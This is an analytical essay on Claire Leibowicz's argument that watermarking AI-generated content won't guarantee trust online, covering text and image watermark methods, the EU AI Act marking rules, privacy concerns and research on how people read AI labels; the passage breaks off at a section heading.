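# Claire Leibowicz's argument that watermarking AI-generated content won't guarantee trust online

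## What Leibowicz argued in August 2023, and what she meant by watermarking

In August 2023 Claire Leibowicz, head of AI and Media Integrity at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, published an op-ed in MIT Technology Review, *Why watermarking AI-generated content won’t guarantee trust online*. It discusses the signals that companies can attach to images, sound, video and text to show that AI made or altered them. Leibowicz supports such signals but questions how much they can help people tell fact from fabrication.

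Leibowicz starts with a fake photograph of a large plume of smoke, supposedly near the Pentagon, that appeared on Facebook on the morning of Monday, 22 May 2023. Accounts with millions of followers soon repeated it on Twitter, including the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge. Just past 10 a.m., the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, dipped about 0.3%, then recovered as word spread that the picture was a hoax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Local authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes, and the building in the picture was not the Pentagon, Tom Kertscher wrote for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

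Leibowicz states without qualification that the image was AI-generated. On the day, Michigan Public (2023) called it "apparently" AI-generated, and the Los Angeles Times noted that its origin remained unclear. The evidence was mostly visual. Nick Waters, of the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, pointed out that a fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers.

### What the companies promised

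On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one about marking AI-generated content. In the White House fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise "robust technical mechanisms", "such as a watermarking system". Leibowicz quotes the line with "measures" instead of "mechanisms" and "watermarking" instead of "a watermarking system", without changing its substance.

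More importantly, the full text of the promise, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is narrower than the fact sheet. It covers only "audio or visual content", and the companies may use "robust provenance, watermarking, or both", so a company could keep its word without watermarking anything. It applies only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and only to those introduced after the company has developed its marking system. It excludes content that is easy to recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

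Leibowicz noticed that the summary suggests every kind of AI output, including text, will carry a mark, while the full commitment does not. Others missed this, including the German broadcaster DW, which reported that the watermarks would cover text even though the same article quoted an official saying the plan "applies to audio and visual content".

Eight more companies joined that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Nobody set up a way to check whether any of the companies kept their commitments, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) identifies as a key design flaw. Its researchers had to rely on public information to score the companies, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which signed later.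 Those scores cover the commitments as a whole, so they are weak evidence about watermarking in particular.

### Who was making the argument

The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, brings together companies, charities, universities and news organisations to write voluntary guidelines on AI. Leibowicz led its work on AI-generated media while studying part-time for a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute on how new visual technologies affect people's belief in what they see.

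Several of the companies whose promises she was assessing help fund the Partnership on AI. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its AI lab DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft gave it its original multi-year grants, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Of the seven companies that signed in July 2023, all but Anthropic are listed as partners (OpenAI under civil society, not industry) in *Meeting the Moment* (2024), the organisation's annual report for 2023, and five had someone on its board. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropies 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The corporate share was probably higher at the time of the op-ed, since Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, describes the philanthropic share as growing.

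The organisation has rules to limit this influence. Partner companies cannot earmark their main contributions for particular projects, the board must have equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, and directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. Leibowicz acknowledges that the organisation's closeness to industry frustrates some people, and regards the tension as typical of bodies that bring different sectors together. In the op-ed she names OpenAI and Microsoft among the organisations committed to her guidelines, but does not mention the funding.

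The op-ed does not read like advocacy for the companies. Leibowicz warns, for instance, against letting large AI firms control who can detect a watermark. The connection is most relevant to her report that policy staff, some of them at tech companies, fear a premature push to label everything. That fear may well be justified, but the firms that would have to do the labelling have other reasons to share it.

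### Several methods under one name

Much of the op-ed is about vocabulary. Leibowicz separates signals meant for the audience from signals meant for machines, a distinction she took from the Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), the guidelines she had worked on. The main terms are these:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disclosure | Any signal that the audience can see or hear | A spoken disclaimer before a synthetic audio clip |
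| Indirect disclosure | Any signal that only software can read | A data field in an image file that names the generator |
| Visible watermark | A mark in the content itself that people can perceive | The "Getty Images" text across that supplier's pictures |
| Invisible watermark | A mark in the content itself that people cannot perceive and a detector can | Google's SynthID |
| Provenance | A record of where content came from and how it was edited, usually in signed metadata | Content Credentials |
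| Label | Text or an icon that a platform or publisher shows beside or over content | Twitter's "manipulated media" notice |

Visible watermarks and labels are both forms of direct disclosure, but a watermark is part of the picture, while a label is on the page around it. Invisible watermarks and provenance records are both indirect. An invisible watermark slightly changes the pixels or sound in a pattern that a matching detector can find. A provenance record is stored in the same file as the content, with a cryptographic signature that lets software check whether anyone has altered the record since it was signed. Content Credentials are provenance records that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of a 2020 project by Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times. Direct and indirect signals often work together, as when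 a platform's software reads the hidden signal and the platform then shows a label.

Leibowicz complains that people use "watermark" for all of this and so misunderstand each other. Suppose one person objects that anyone can crop a watermark out, and another replies that it runs through the whole image. Both may be right if the first means a logo in the corner and the second means a hidden pattern. Or suppose a campaigner warns that watermarks could expose a photographer to the police. The risk is serious if the watermark is a record that carries the photographer's name, but much smaller if it is a pattern that shows only which model made the content. If a law requires "watermarking" without defining it, nobody can tell which of these objections applies.

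Documents from her own organisation, the Partnership on AI, support her. Its February 2023 guidelines list watermarking as a direct disclosure but not as an indirect one, although a hidden watermark is plainly indirect. *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods*, which the organisation published that December, resolved this by separating visible from invisible watermarks. It also acknowledges that some of the organisation's partners use "provenance" for every indirect method. The field still has no agreed usage. NIST, the US standards agency, counts watermarks as one kind of provenance tracking in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), whereas the White House commitments had treated provenance and watermarking as alternatives.

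### The argument and the six questions

Leibowicz proceeds by asking questions and never sets her case out as a proof. Put into steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. People could benefit from knowing when AI has made or altered what they see, so some form of disclosure is needed.
2. "Watermark" is a name for several methods with different strengths, so a claim about one may be false of another.
3. A hidden signal is useful only if it survives tampering, if the right people can detect it, and if it does not endanger whoever made the content. None of these is assured.
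4. A signal that passes those tests may still fail to help the audience, because people can misread what it means.
5. Visible marks on AI-generated content may also lower trust in content that is real.
6. A statement that AI was used describes how content was made. It does not settle whether the content's claim is true.
7. Therefore disclosure will not by itself enable people to tell fact from fabrication, and companies and policymakers should evaluate each method separately before relying on it.

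Most of these steps are empirical, and better engineering or design could weaken them. But even if every mark were permanent and every reader understood it, knowing how something was made would not establish whether it is true. Leibowicz raises this point only near the end, though she introduces it with the words "most important".

NIST came to a similar view in November 2024, writing that transparency about content's origins may contribute to trustworthiness but does not guarantee it. The Partnership on AI had hosted a workshop with NIST on the subject that March, so this support is not wholly independent.

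The six questions are meant to be put to any proposed method. In her order:

1. Can someone tamper with the watermark? Leibowicz says that people can remove or alter both visible and invisible marks, though not easily.
2. Does it hold up equally well in different media? Hidden signals are much easier to disrupt in text than in images, sound or video, which she thinks is the likely reason the companies promised nothing about text.
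3. Who can detect an invisible signal? If everyone can, bad actors may exploit the detector. If only a few large companies can, they become the gatekeepers.
4. Does it preserve privacy? Her example is a human rights defender whose photographs of abuses carry identifying information that an authoritarian government could read.
5. Do visible disclosures help audiences understand what AI did? In her 2021 research, one participant took Twitter's "manipulated media" label to mean that "the media" was manipulating him.
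6. Could visible marks on AI content reduce trust in real content? She calls the result the liar's dividend, meaning general doubt that spreads to genuine material.

The first four are mainly about whether a signal is sound and safe to use, and the last two about how it affects the people who see it.

### Following the Pentagon picture

A signal can change what people do only if someone applies it, it survives, someone detects it, a platform shows it, readers understand it, and someone acts on it. Leibowicz's op-ed doesn't list these steps, but most of her questions are about one of them. If each step independently worked 90% of the time, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time.

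The picture of 22 May would have had no mark to detect if its maker used ordinary editing software or a generator that doesn't add one. The White House commitments would not have helped with any tool available that month, since they apply only to later and more powerful models from the companies that signed. If the picture did have a mark, the mark would have had to survive being reposted from Facebook to Twitter and from one account to the next. A screenshot discards signed metadata, and a crop can remove a logo. An invisible watermark would have been more likely to survive.

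Next, Twitter would have needed the right detector. Under the commitments, each company builds a tool that recognises the output of its own system, so a platform with a picture of unknown origin might have to try several. Twitter would also have had trouble showing the result, because contributors to Community Notes, its system of crowdsourced corrections, could not yet attach a note to an image so that it would appear on every matching copy. PetaPixel's *Twitter Expands Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Following Phony Viral Photo* (2023) reports that Twitter began testing that feature on 30 May, eight days after the hoax.

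Even if the picture had been labeled "AI-generated", the label would not have proved that there was no explosion, because people can illustrate a true report with a synthetic image. Facebook eventually labeled the original post "false information", based on the work of independent fact-checkers. That label directly addressed the claim, rather than how the picture was made.

Leibowicz suggests that platforms could have cut the picture's distribution or labelled it sooner, which might have prevented the confusion and the market dip. That may be right, but they had little time. The Arlington County Fire Department tweeted a denial of the explosion just before 10:30, and accounts that had spread the picture began deleting it. All six steps would have had to finish before that tweet to make a difference.

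### What she does not claim

Leibowicz calls it "unclear" whether a watermark would have helped Twitter users in this case, but she does not say that watermarks are useless. The word "guarantee" appears only in the headline; in the text she calls disclosure methods "a good start" that "aren't a quick fix". She insists that their problems do not excuse inaction or less transparency. She also mentions the value of AI-generated content for art and accessibility, and does not treat it as suspect in itself.

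She also doesn't propose a substitute. She mentions media literacy, the ability to judge the source, context and accuracy of content, only once and in passing, as a "noble endeavor" that disclosure might serve. She made a fuller case for it thirteen months later in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024), arguing that libraries and other trusted civic institutions should take a larger part in teaching it, and that policymakers should explore labels written by communities of users.

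## Whether the mark itself can be relied on

Leibowicz's first two questions are about tampering and durability. Text watermarks are still weak, as they were in 2023, although some companies now use them. Her view that marks are difficult to remove holds up fairly well for invisible marks in images, but visible marks and signed metadata are much easier to remove than she implied.

### How a text watermark works

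A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. A watermark steers these choices into a pattern that only someone with the right key can recognise. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before each choice, the software uses the previous token to set a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, making the model more likely to choose them. The lists change at every step, so a reader won't see the same words turning up too often.

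The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone writing without the key would use about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text would exceed about three times in 100,000.

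Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones. Unmarked text would contain about 100 by chance, so z ≈ 5.7, which is strong evidence. A text of 20 tokens with 14 green ones has the same proportion, but z ≈ 1.8, and unmarked text would score at least that high about one time in 17. With 70% green tokens, a text needs 100 tokens to reach the threshold.

Predictable text is hard to mark. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", so a watermark either has no effect there or damages the sentence. Computer code and lists of facts have the same problem.

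Editing weakens the mark gradually. For a strict version of the scheme, in which every token starts green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that an expert attacker who changes 200 of 1,000 tokens still leaves a z-score of about 6.3. Removing the mark from a long text generally means changing at least a quarter of it. That is tedious by hand, but another language model can paraphrase the whole text in seconds.

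### Text watermarks in use

Google's system for text, SynthID-Text, chooses words by a different method, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes as a tournament. The model draws candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities. The key and the last few tokens give each candidate a series of random scores, and the candidates compete in pairs, round by round, until one is left. Averaged over the random scores, each token is as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark. The detector checks whether a text's tokens score higher than chance would predict, so it too needs a long enough text and a model that had some freedom in choosing words.

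Google tested its watermark on live users of its Gemini chatbot, comparing nearly 20 million responses, some watermarked and some not. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers worse. The live test didn't measure detection, so it doesn't show whether the watermark survives. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately on smaller models, and acknowledge that edits and paraphrasing weaken the watermark and that attackers may remove or forge it.

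Anthropic has adopted a version of the same method, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). By early December 2026, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and warned that six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes certain settings. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio, though CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* describes the company as testing a watermark for ChatGPT's text.

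Leibowicz's warning that a method could be great for images "but useless for text" now looks too strong. But even a mark that survives shows only that Claude probably chose many of the words. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose all the words, while an essay it lightly proofread may contain too few of its choices for the mark to be detectable. Anda Bologa, who wrote the CEPA article, gives the example of an analyst who researches a subject for a week and then asks an AI to make the English sound natural. The watermark would show that an AI worked on the wording, but not who did the thinking.

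### Images, sound and signed metadata

Images and sound hold far more data than text, which leaves more room for a hidden signal, as Scientific American's *Tech Companies' New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn't Enough* explains. Google's image system adds its mark after the picture is complete. One neural network writes the mark and another reads it. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

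In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe a watermark they designed to survive everyday changes such as compression. They consider perfect security impossible, so they tried to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. They regard visible watermarks as ineffective now that deep learning can remove them.

Signed metadata has a different weakness, which is that it can disappear despite the signature. People lose it by accident when they re-save a file, convert it to another format or take a screenshot, and a platform may strip it out on upload. A picture without signed metadata could therefore be a real photograph, an AI image whose maker removed the metadata, or an AI image that somebody innocently re-saved.

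Forgery may be the more worrying kind of tampering. Removing a mark takes the warning off a fake, but adding one can make a genuine picture of a real event look like AI output. Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta make this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), and argue that the incentive to forge marks will grow as the public trusts them more. Signed records are vulnerable too, since researchers have attached valid signatures to forged images, according to Goldman (2025) in *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*.

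The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers watermarking unlikely to work because most schemes so far have proved easy to remove. That is a fair description of visible marks, metadata, and watermarks in text that someone is willing to rewrite. It is less fair to the best image watermarks, which should be judged by how much effort an attacker needs to remove them.

### What European law now requires

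Since Leibowicz wrote, the EU has made marking AI-generated content, including text, a legal duty rather than a promise. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI must mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. People and organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) sets out a further duty to tell users when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot.

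Systems on the market before 2 August had a grace period until 2 December 2026. It covered only the machine-readable marks, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, which puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that providers don't have to mark content in circulation before August. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged.

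The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns this into more specific commitments. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept it as a way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Companies that don't sign must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

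The Code, like Leibowicz, says that methods differ and none is enough alone. Images, sound, video and text in files such as PDFs generally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so that one may survive where the other fails. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. At that length a watermark can produce strong evidence, as in the example of 140 green tokens, but the evidence would be weaker if the text were predictable or heavily edited.

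Signatories must check how well their marks withstand screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, translation, and deliberate attempts at removal or forgery. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that there are no recognised benchmarks yet, so for now companies test their systems against internal standards, and regulators can review the results. Outsiders therefore have little independent evidence about which marks last.

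The Code also covers visible labels. The EU has designed a common set of icons, which are optional for publishers. Whatever label a signatory chooses must be immediately noticeable and normally part of the content itself, and a task force will develop the icon further, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. In *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, Leibowicz's organisation, Partnership on AI, had recommended a similar standard icon that leads to further information and can be more or less prominent depending on the content. Meta, which signed the Code in July, worries about the opposite outcome, a growing array of labels that overwhelms people, according to Reinisch (2026) in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

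### Who can check for a mark

Leibowicz's third question, about who can detect an invisible signal, poses a dilemma. An open detector lets attackers check whether they have removed the signal, but if the detector is closed, everyone else has to take the company's word for what is AI-generated.

Signed metadata largely avoids this problem. Anyone with standard software can verify a signature without learning the secret key used to make it. It is harder to let the public check for an invisible watermark, because a detector may reveal information about the mark.

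Under the Code, if the general public can see a system's output, they must also be able to use its detector, normally for free. For watermarks in plain text, however, companies may limit access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The stated reason is that these detectors are less reliable and could mislead people, whereas Leibowicz is concerned about attackers. Bontcheva and colleagues intend the restriction to end once better detectors become standard.

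The Partnership on AI recommended tiered access in its submission, but mostly for detectors that look for unintended traces of AI generation. These detectors work even on unmarked content, but they are never completely accurate, they go out of date, and bad actors can learn to evade them. The Code lets companies restrict such detectors too. The submission does little to resolve the op-ed's dilemma about watermark readers.

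Text detection is still mostly closed to the public. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check a file for its signed record, but in early December 2026 its text detector was in private preview. Researchers, media organisations and similar groups could apply for access, as could some businesses that needed to check their own output. An ordinary reader had no way to test whether Claude had written a paragraph. Google's image verification service was also open only to "trusted testers" in October 2025.

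Even an open detector usually recognises only its own company's marks. Anthropic says its key can't show whether another AI wrote a text, or confirm that a human did. Twitter would have had the same problem with the Pentagon picture. Signatories to the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could, for instance, build a shared detector or add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use.

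### Models that add no mark

Watermarking depends on someone adding the mark. Leibowicz warned that bad actors might turn to open-source tools that don't add one, and other critics have made this a central objection to mandatory watermarking. Nate Sharadin (2023) argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if nobody can tell human content from AI content once the mark is missing, the regulation is "effectively toothless". He compares it to a law that requires a label on homemade banknotes. If people can easily remove the label and the notes otherwise look real, nobody has reason to trust any note.

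Open models make the problem worse because users can change the software. Klyman and DiResta point out that a trivial edit switches off the watermark in Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator. The EU Code can do little about this. It encourages developers to build watermarks into the models themselves, and for open-source systems they need only tell users in the documentation not to tamper with the metadata. The Partnership on AI was concerned that the drafters had weakened an earlier provision on model-level marking, though it accepted that a mandate could burden open-source and smaller developers.

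Others reply that partial coverage still helps. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* makes this case for widely used models but concedes that it helps little where the stakes are high. The Council on Foreign Relations article criticizes watermarking but calls it "worth pursuing" because it adds friction for the average user.

The strength of the objection depends on who made the content. Suppose that half of 100 pictures are AI-generated, and 40 of those 50 carry a detectable mark. The mark is useful here because software can identify most of the AI pictures, and only 10 of the 60 unmarked ones are AI-generated. But those 10 won't be a random sample, because a person who plans to deceive has good reason to choose a tool that doesn't add a mark. Sharadin's banknotes are therefore a good argument against trusting unmarked content, but not against using a mark when there is one, since plenty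 of misleading pictures come from people who made them as a joke or never thought about watermarks.

### Privacy

Leibowicz's fourth question is about privacy. A mark could endanger the human rights defender in her example, who photographs abuses, and she points out that merely knowing a mark could identify an activist might discourage people from speaking out. She credits WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, with the underlying argument that any system for tracing content may expose the person who made it. WITNESS has since pressed the EU to take account of privacy and possible misuse by governments, as its *Privacy First Transparency* recounts.

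The photographer in her example hasn't used AI. The danger comes from extending provenance records to cameras and editing software so that people can prove their pictures are real. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes how a journalist trying to send a clip anonymously to a press freedom group could accidentally include her name, because she doesn't know to check the exported file's Content Credentials.

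In 2025, the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, criticised the C2PA standard behind those records more broadly. Goldman reported that the metadata can include the time, location, editing history and links to identity systems, including government IDs. The Forum also objects to C2PA's "trust lists" of recognised participants, because small news outlets and independent creators may struggle to get onto them, and others may then dismiss their work.

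The main answer to the privacy objection is that the system is technically opt-in. Critics reply that this choice may not be very free, since people could come to distrust content without credentials, and that TikTok opts its users in automatically. Both points seem right. Opting in is voluntary today, but staying out will become harder as the standard succeeds.

The problem is easier to solve for AI-generated content, because a mark only has to identify the AI system, not the person using it. Access Now's *Watermarking generative AI* makes the same distinction. Anthropic says that neither its text watermark nor its file credentials identify the user. The Code encourages signatories to keep private information out of the record and, if a user asks to include some, to store it separately from the AI disclosure. Detectors can also be a privacy risk, because a journalist may have to upload a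 sensitive file to check it. The Code therefore requires companies to delete the file immediately afterwards.

An invisible watermark isn't automatically anonymous. Gowal and colleagues describe marks that carry several bits of extra information, and with enough bits a company could in principle identify an individual account. For real photographs, the conflict between credibility and anonymity is harder to avoid, because the details that would help a court believe a picture of abuse, such as who took it, where and when, would also help the police find the photographer.

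## What people take a label to mean

Leibowicz's fifth question is whether visible disclosures help people understand what AI did. Her example is a man who thought Twitter's "manipulated media" label meant "the media" was manipulating him.

Her MIT Technology Review op-ed attributes the man's story to "my 2021 research" without naming a study. He was probably one of the people she interviewed with Emily Saltz and Claire Wardle for a project they presented at a 2021 conference, since the interviewers showed people the same "manipulated media" label. But their working paper doesn't mention him, so the story depends on the op-ed. His mistake is easy to understand, because "manipulated media" could mean an edited video or a press under someone's control, but one case can't show how common the mistake is.

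### Leibowicz's own studies

For *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (2020), Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle interviewed 15 Americans for an hour each. They chose people who got news from at least one site with a poor record for accuracy. The interviewees looked at a doctored photo of a shark on a highway, with labels in the styles of Reddit, Instagram and Twitter. Eight thought platforms had a responsibility to make clear what was false. The other seven found labels judgmental or paternalistic, and one said, "I don't want Instagram and Twitter to be the police."

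Another 23 people then kept a diary for 11 days, recording pictures and videos that carried a label or provoked a strong reaction. Only 14 of the 121 items they logged had labels, none of them from Twitter. When asked beforehand what did the most harm, many named cropping, selective editing and deepfakes. But the harmful items they recorded were more often pictures in a misleading context, or material they considered accurate that someone had dismissed as false, and a label about AI would do little for either problem.

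Leibowicz writes that people often see disclosures as "paternalistic, biased, and punitive", which almost exactly matches the working paper's wording. She leaves out the eight interviewees who wanted platforms to label. She also applies the complaint to labels that don't judge whether content is true, although most of the hostility in the studies was towards fact-checkers' verdicts. An AI label is less accusatory, so people may resent it less. One interviewee preferred Twitter's label to Facebook's because it seemed to come from a machine rather than from human checkers.

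In *Labeling Misinformation Isn’t Enough* (2021), Saltz and Leibowicz write that everyone who reacted with scepticism or outrage was a Republican or an Independent. The interviews show well why some people reject labels, but the figure of seven out of 15 can't be used to estimate how many Americans do.

In *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood*, Saltz, Barari and colleagues (2021) report a March 2021 survey of 1,207 people from an opt-in online panel, matched to the US population on age, gender and income. About 49% had encountered a platform's response to misinformation, such as a label, since the 2020 election. About 40% believed that platforms checked most or all content for accuracy, and 17.5% weren't sure.

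That 40% may not be the serious misunderstanding it looks like, because the researchers admit that they don't know the right answer either. If software scans every post, the platform has in one sense checked everything. The suspicion of bias is clearer evidence for Leibowicz's argument. Among people who had seen labels they thought were wrong, 59% of strong Republicans and 43% of strong Democrats blamed biased judgment.

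Support for intervening varied little whether platforms labelled posts, removed them or showed them to fewer people. People seemed to disagree mainly about whether platforms should intervene at all, which suggests that a better label may not win over its opponents. But these findings concern attitudes, and people can dislike a label and still understand it. Saltz, Barari and colleagues themselves warn that an unpopular intervention may still work.

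Leibowicz's research supports part of her claim by showing that many people distrust labels and whoever applies them. It provides much less evidence about whether people understand an AI label, which she hadn't tested.

### What AI labels do to belief

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) have since run that kind of test in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some people saw the post without a label and others with one of several labels. After a distracting task, everyone rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

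Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, a "false" label by 0.23 and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves an average person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.27 to about the 39th. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

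These effects are modest and may be smaller on a real feed, where more things compete with a label for attention, but they are still benefits that Leibowicz's argument has to account for. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people and also found that labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, though the labels had side effects on other posts. In a 2023 experiment, Feng and colleagues gave 595 people in the US and Britain fuller provenance records. The records often made people doubt deceptive pictures, but an incomplete or invalid record led some to disbelieve honest pictures.

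Lower belief doesn't prove that people understood the label. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants what they had learned from it. Participants said the labels that mentioned AI helped them most to understand how the image was made. But on average they also said that every label helped them at least "somewhat" to tell whether the content was true, even the plain "AI-generated" one, which contains no information about that. All the posts in this study were misleading, so people who took the label as a sign that a post was misleading happened to be right. This is much better evidence for Leibowicz's worry than the man with the Twitter label, because it shows people in a large sample treating a statement about how content was made as a hint about whether it was true.

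People also overestimate how much AI did. Wittenberg and colleagues recount Altay and Gilardi's finding that an "AI-generated" label made people less willing to believe or share news headlines, even true ones, because they assumed AI had written the whole story. In *Understanding AI transparency*, a review of the research for the EU's work on labels, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) likewise argue that a generic label can fail even at simple transparency, since it makes a lightly edited article look as if AI wrote it.

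### Sharing, and trust in whoever discloses

Someone can doubt a post and still share it because it's funny. The "AI-generated" label changed people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment and by 0.07 in the second, neither of which was distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment, "artificial", "manipulated" and "false", made people less willing to share.

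Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs and found no effect on engagement, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. But *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two newer studies in which engagement with AI-labelled content fell. The question is open, and surveys may be a poor way to settle it because people can only guess what they would do on a real feed. A label that doesn't affect sharing may be ideal for a company that wants to inform users without discouraging harmless AI content, but it's close to useless for one that wants to stop a hoax.

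The clearest harm from disclosing AI use seems to fall on the person who discloses it. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), and found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when participants already suspected AI use. Even honest creators therefore have a reason not to disclose, which is a serious problem for any system that relies on creators to label their own work.

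Giving a reason for using AI may soften the penalty. Li and Lu found that people responded better to an AI-generated news image when told it protected someone's privacy than when told it saved money. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) reports that the news organisation still lost trust compared with one that used a photograph.

LeeYouk and Karahalios also show that a loss of trust isn't always a failure. They showed 15 people posts about a US-Iran conflict, some with AI-generated or AI-edited images. For one invented picture of a world leader, viewers rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.53 out of 5 and their trust in the picture at 1.73. They seem to have appreciated the honesty and doubted the image, which is a sensible response to a fake picture.

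### Wording, detail and placement

According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly associated "AI generated" with AI but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. Twitter's label was therefore accusatory as well as ambiguous. The accusation may be appropriate for a hoax but would be unfair on a harmless edit. It probably also helps explain why "manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-generated" did.

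Helberger and colleagues recommend adding detail to vague labels by explaining whether AI generated or only edited the content, what sources it drew on and what editorial standards apply. They also recommend letting users filter AI content, so that people can act on this information.

But more detail can create new misunderstandings. In *More Human or More AI?* (2026), Kusters, Prajod and colleagues had 32 people read news articles with four kinds of disclosure. A written statement was the least effective at explaining how journalists and AI had shared the work, and a chatbot that answered questions gave the most depth. The other two were timelines that presented the same facts in different layouts. The timeline organised by who did what made AI's part look larger in articles that people had mostly written, while the one organised by task made the human part look larger in articles that were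 mostly AI's work.

More detailed disclosures don't necessarily increase trust either. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe an experiment in which fuller disclosures on news articles led people to check sources more but trust the articles less and be less interested in subscribing, even though participants had said they preferred detail. A media literacy teacher would arguably welcome the extra checking, but a newspaper deciding whether to adopt the disclosures may be more concerned about the drop in trust and interest in subscribing.

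People also have to notice the label. Wittenberg and colleagues put theirs in a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first glance. A screen that covers the picture until the user clicks is harder to miss, but several of Leibowicz's interviewees found this style offensive or called it censorship. She and her colleagues had also warned in a set of design principles that covering a picture can make people curious to see it. Ide and colleagues interviewed visually impaired people who struggled to use visual labels, partly because of inconsistent design.

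A noticeable label needs to be correct. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces had no label, some a correct one and some a false one. Brain responses were much the same for real and generated faces, but differed with the labels. False labels prompted extra processing, so the viewers weren't simply passive. But if a face offers no reliable clue to its origin, viewers have little basis for rejecting a false label.

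### Who applies the label

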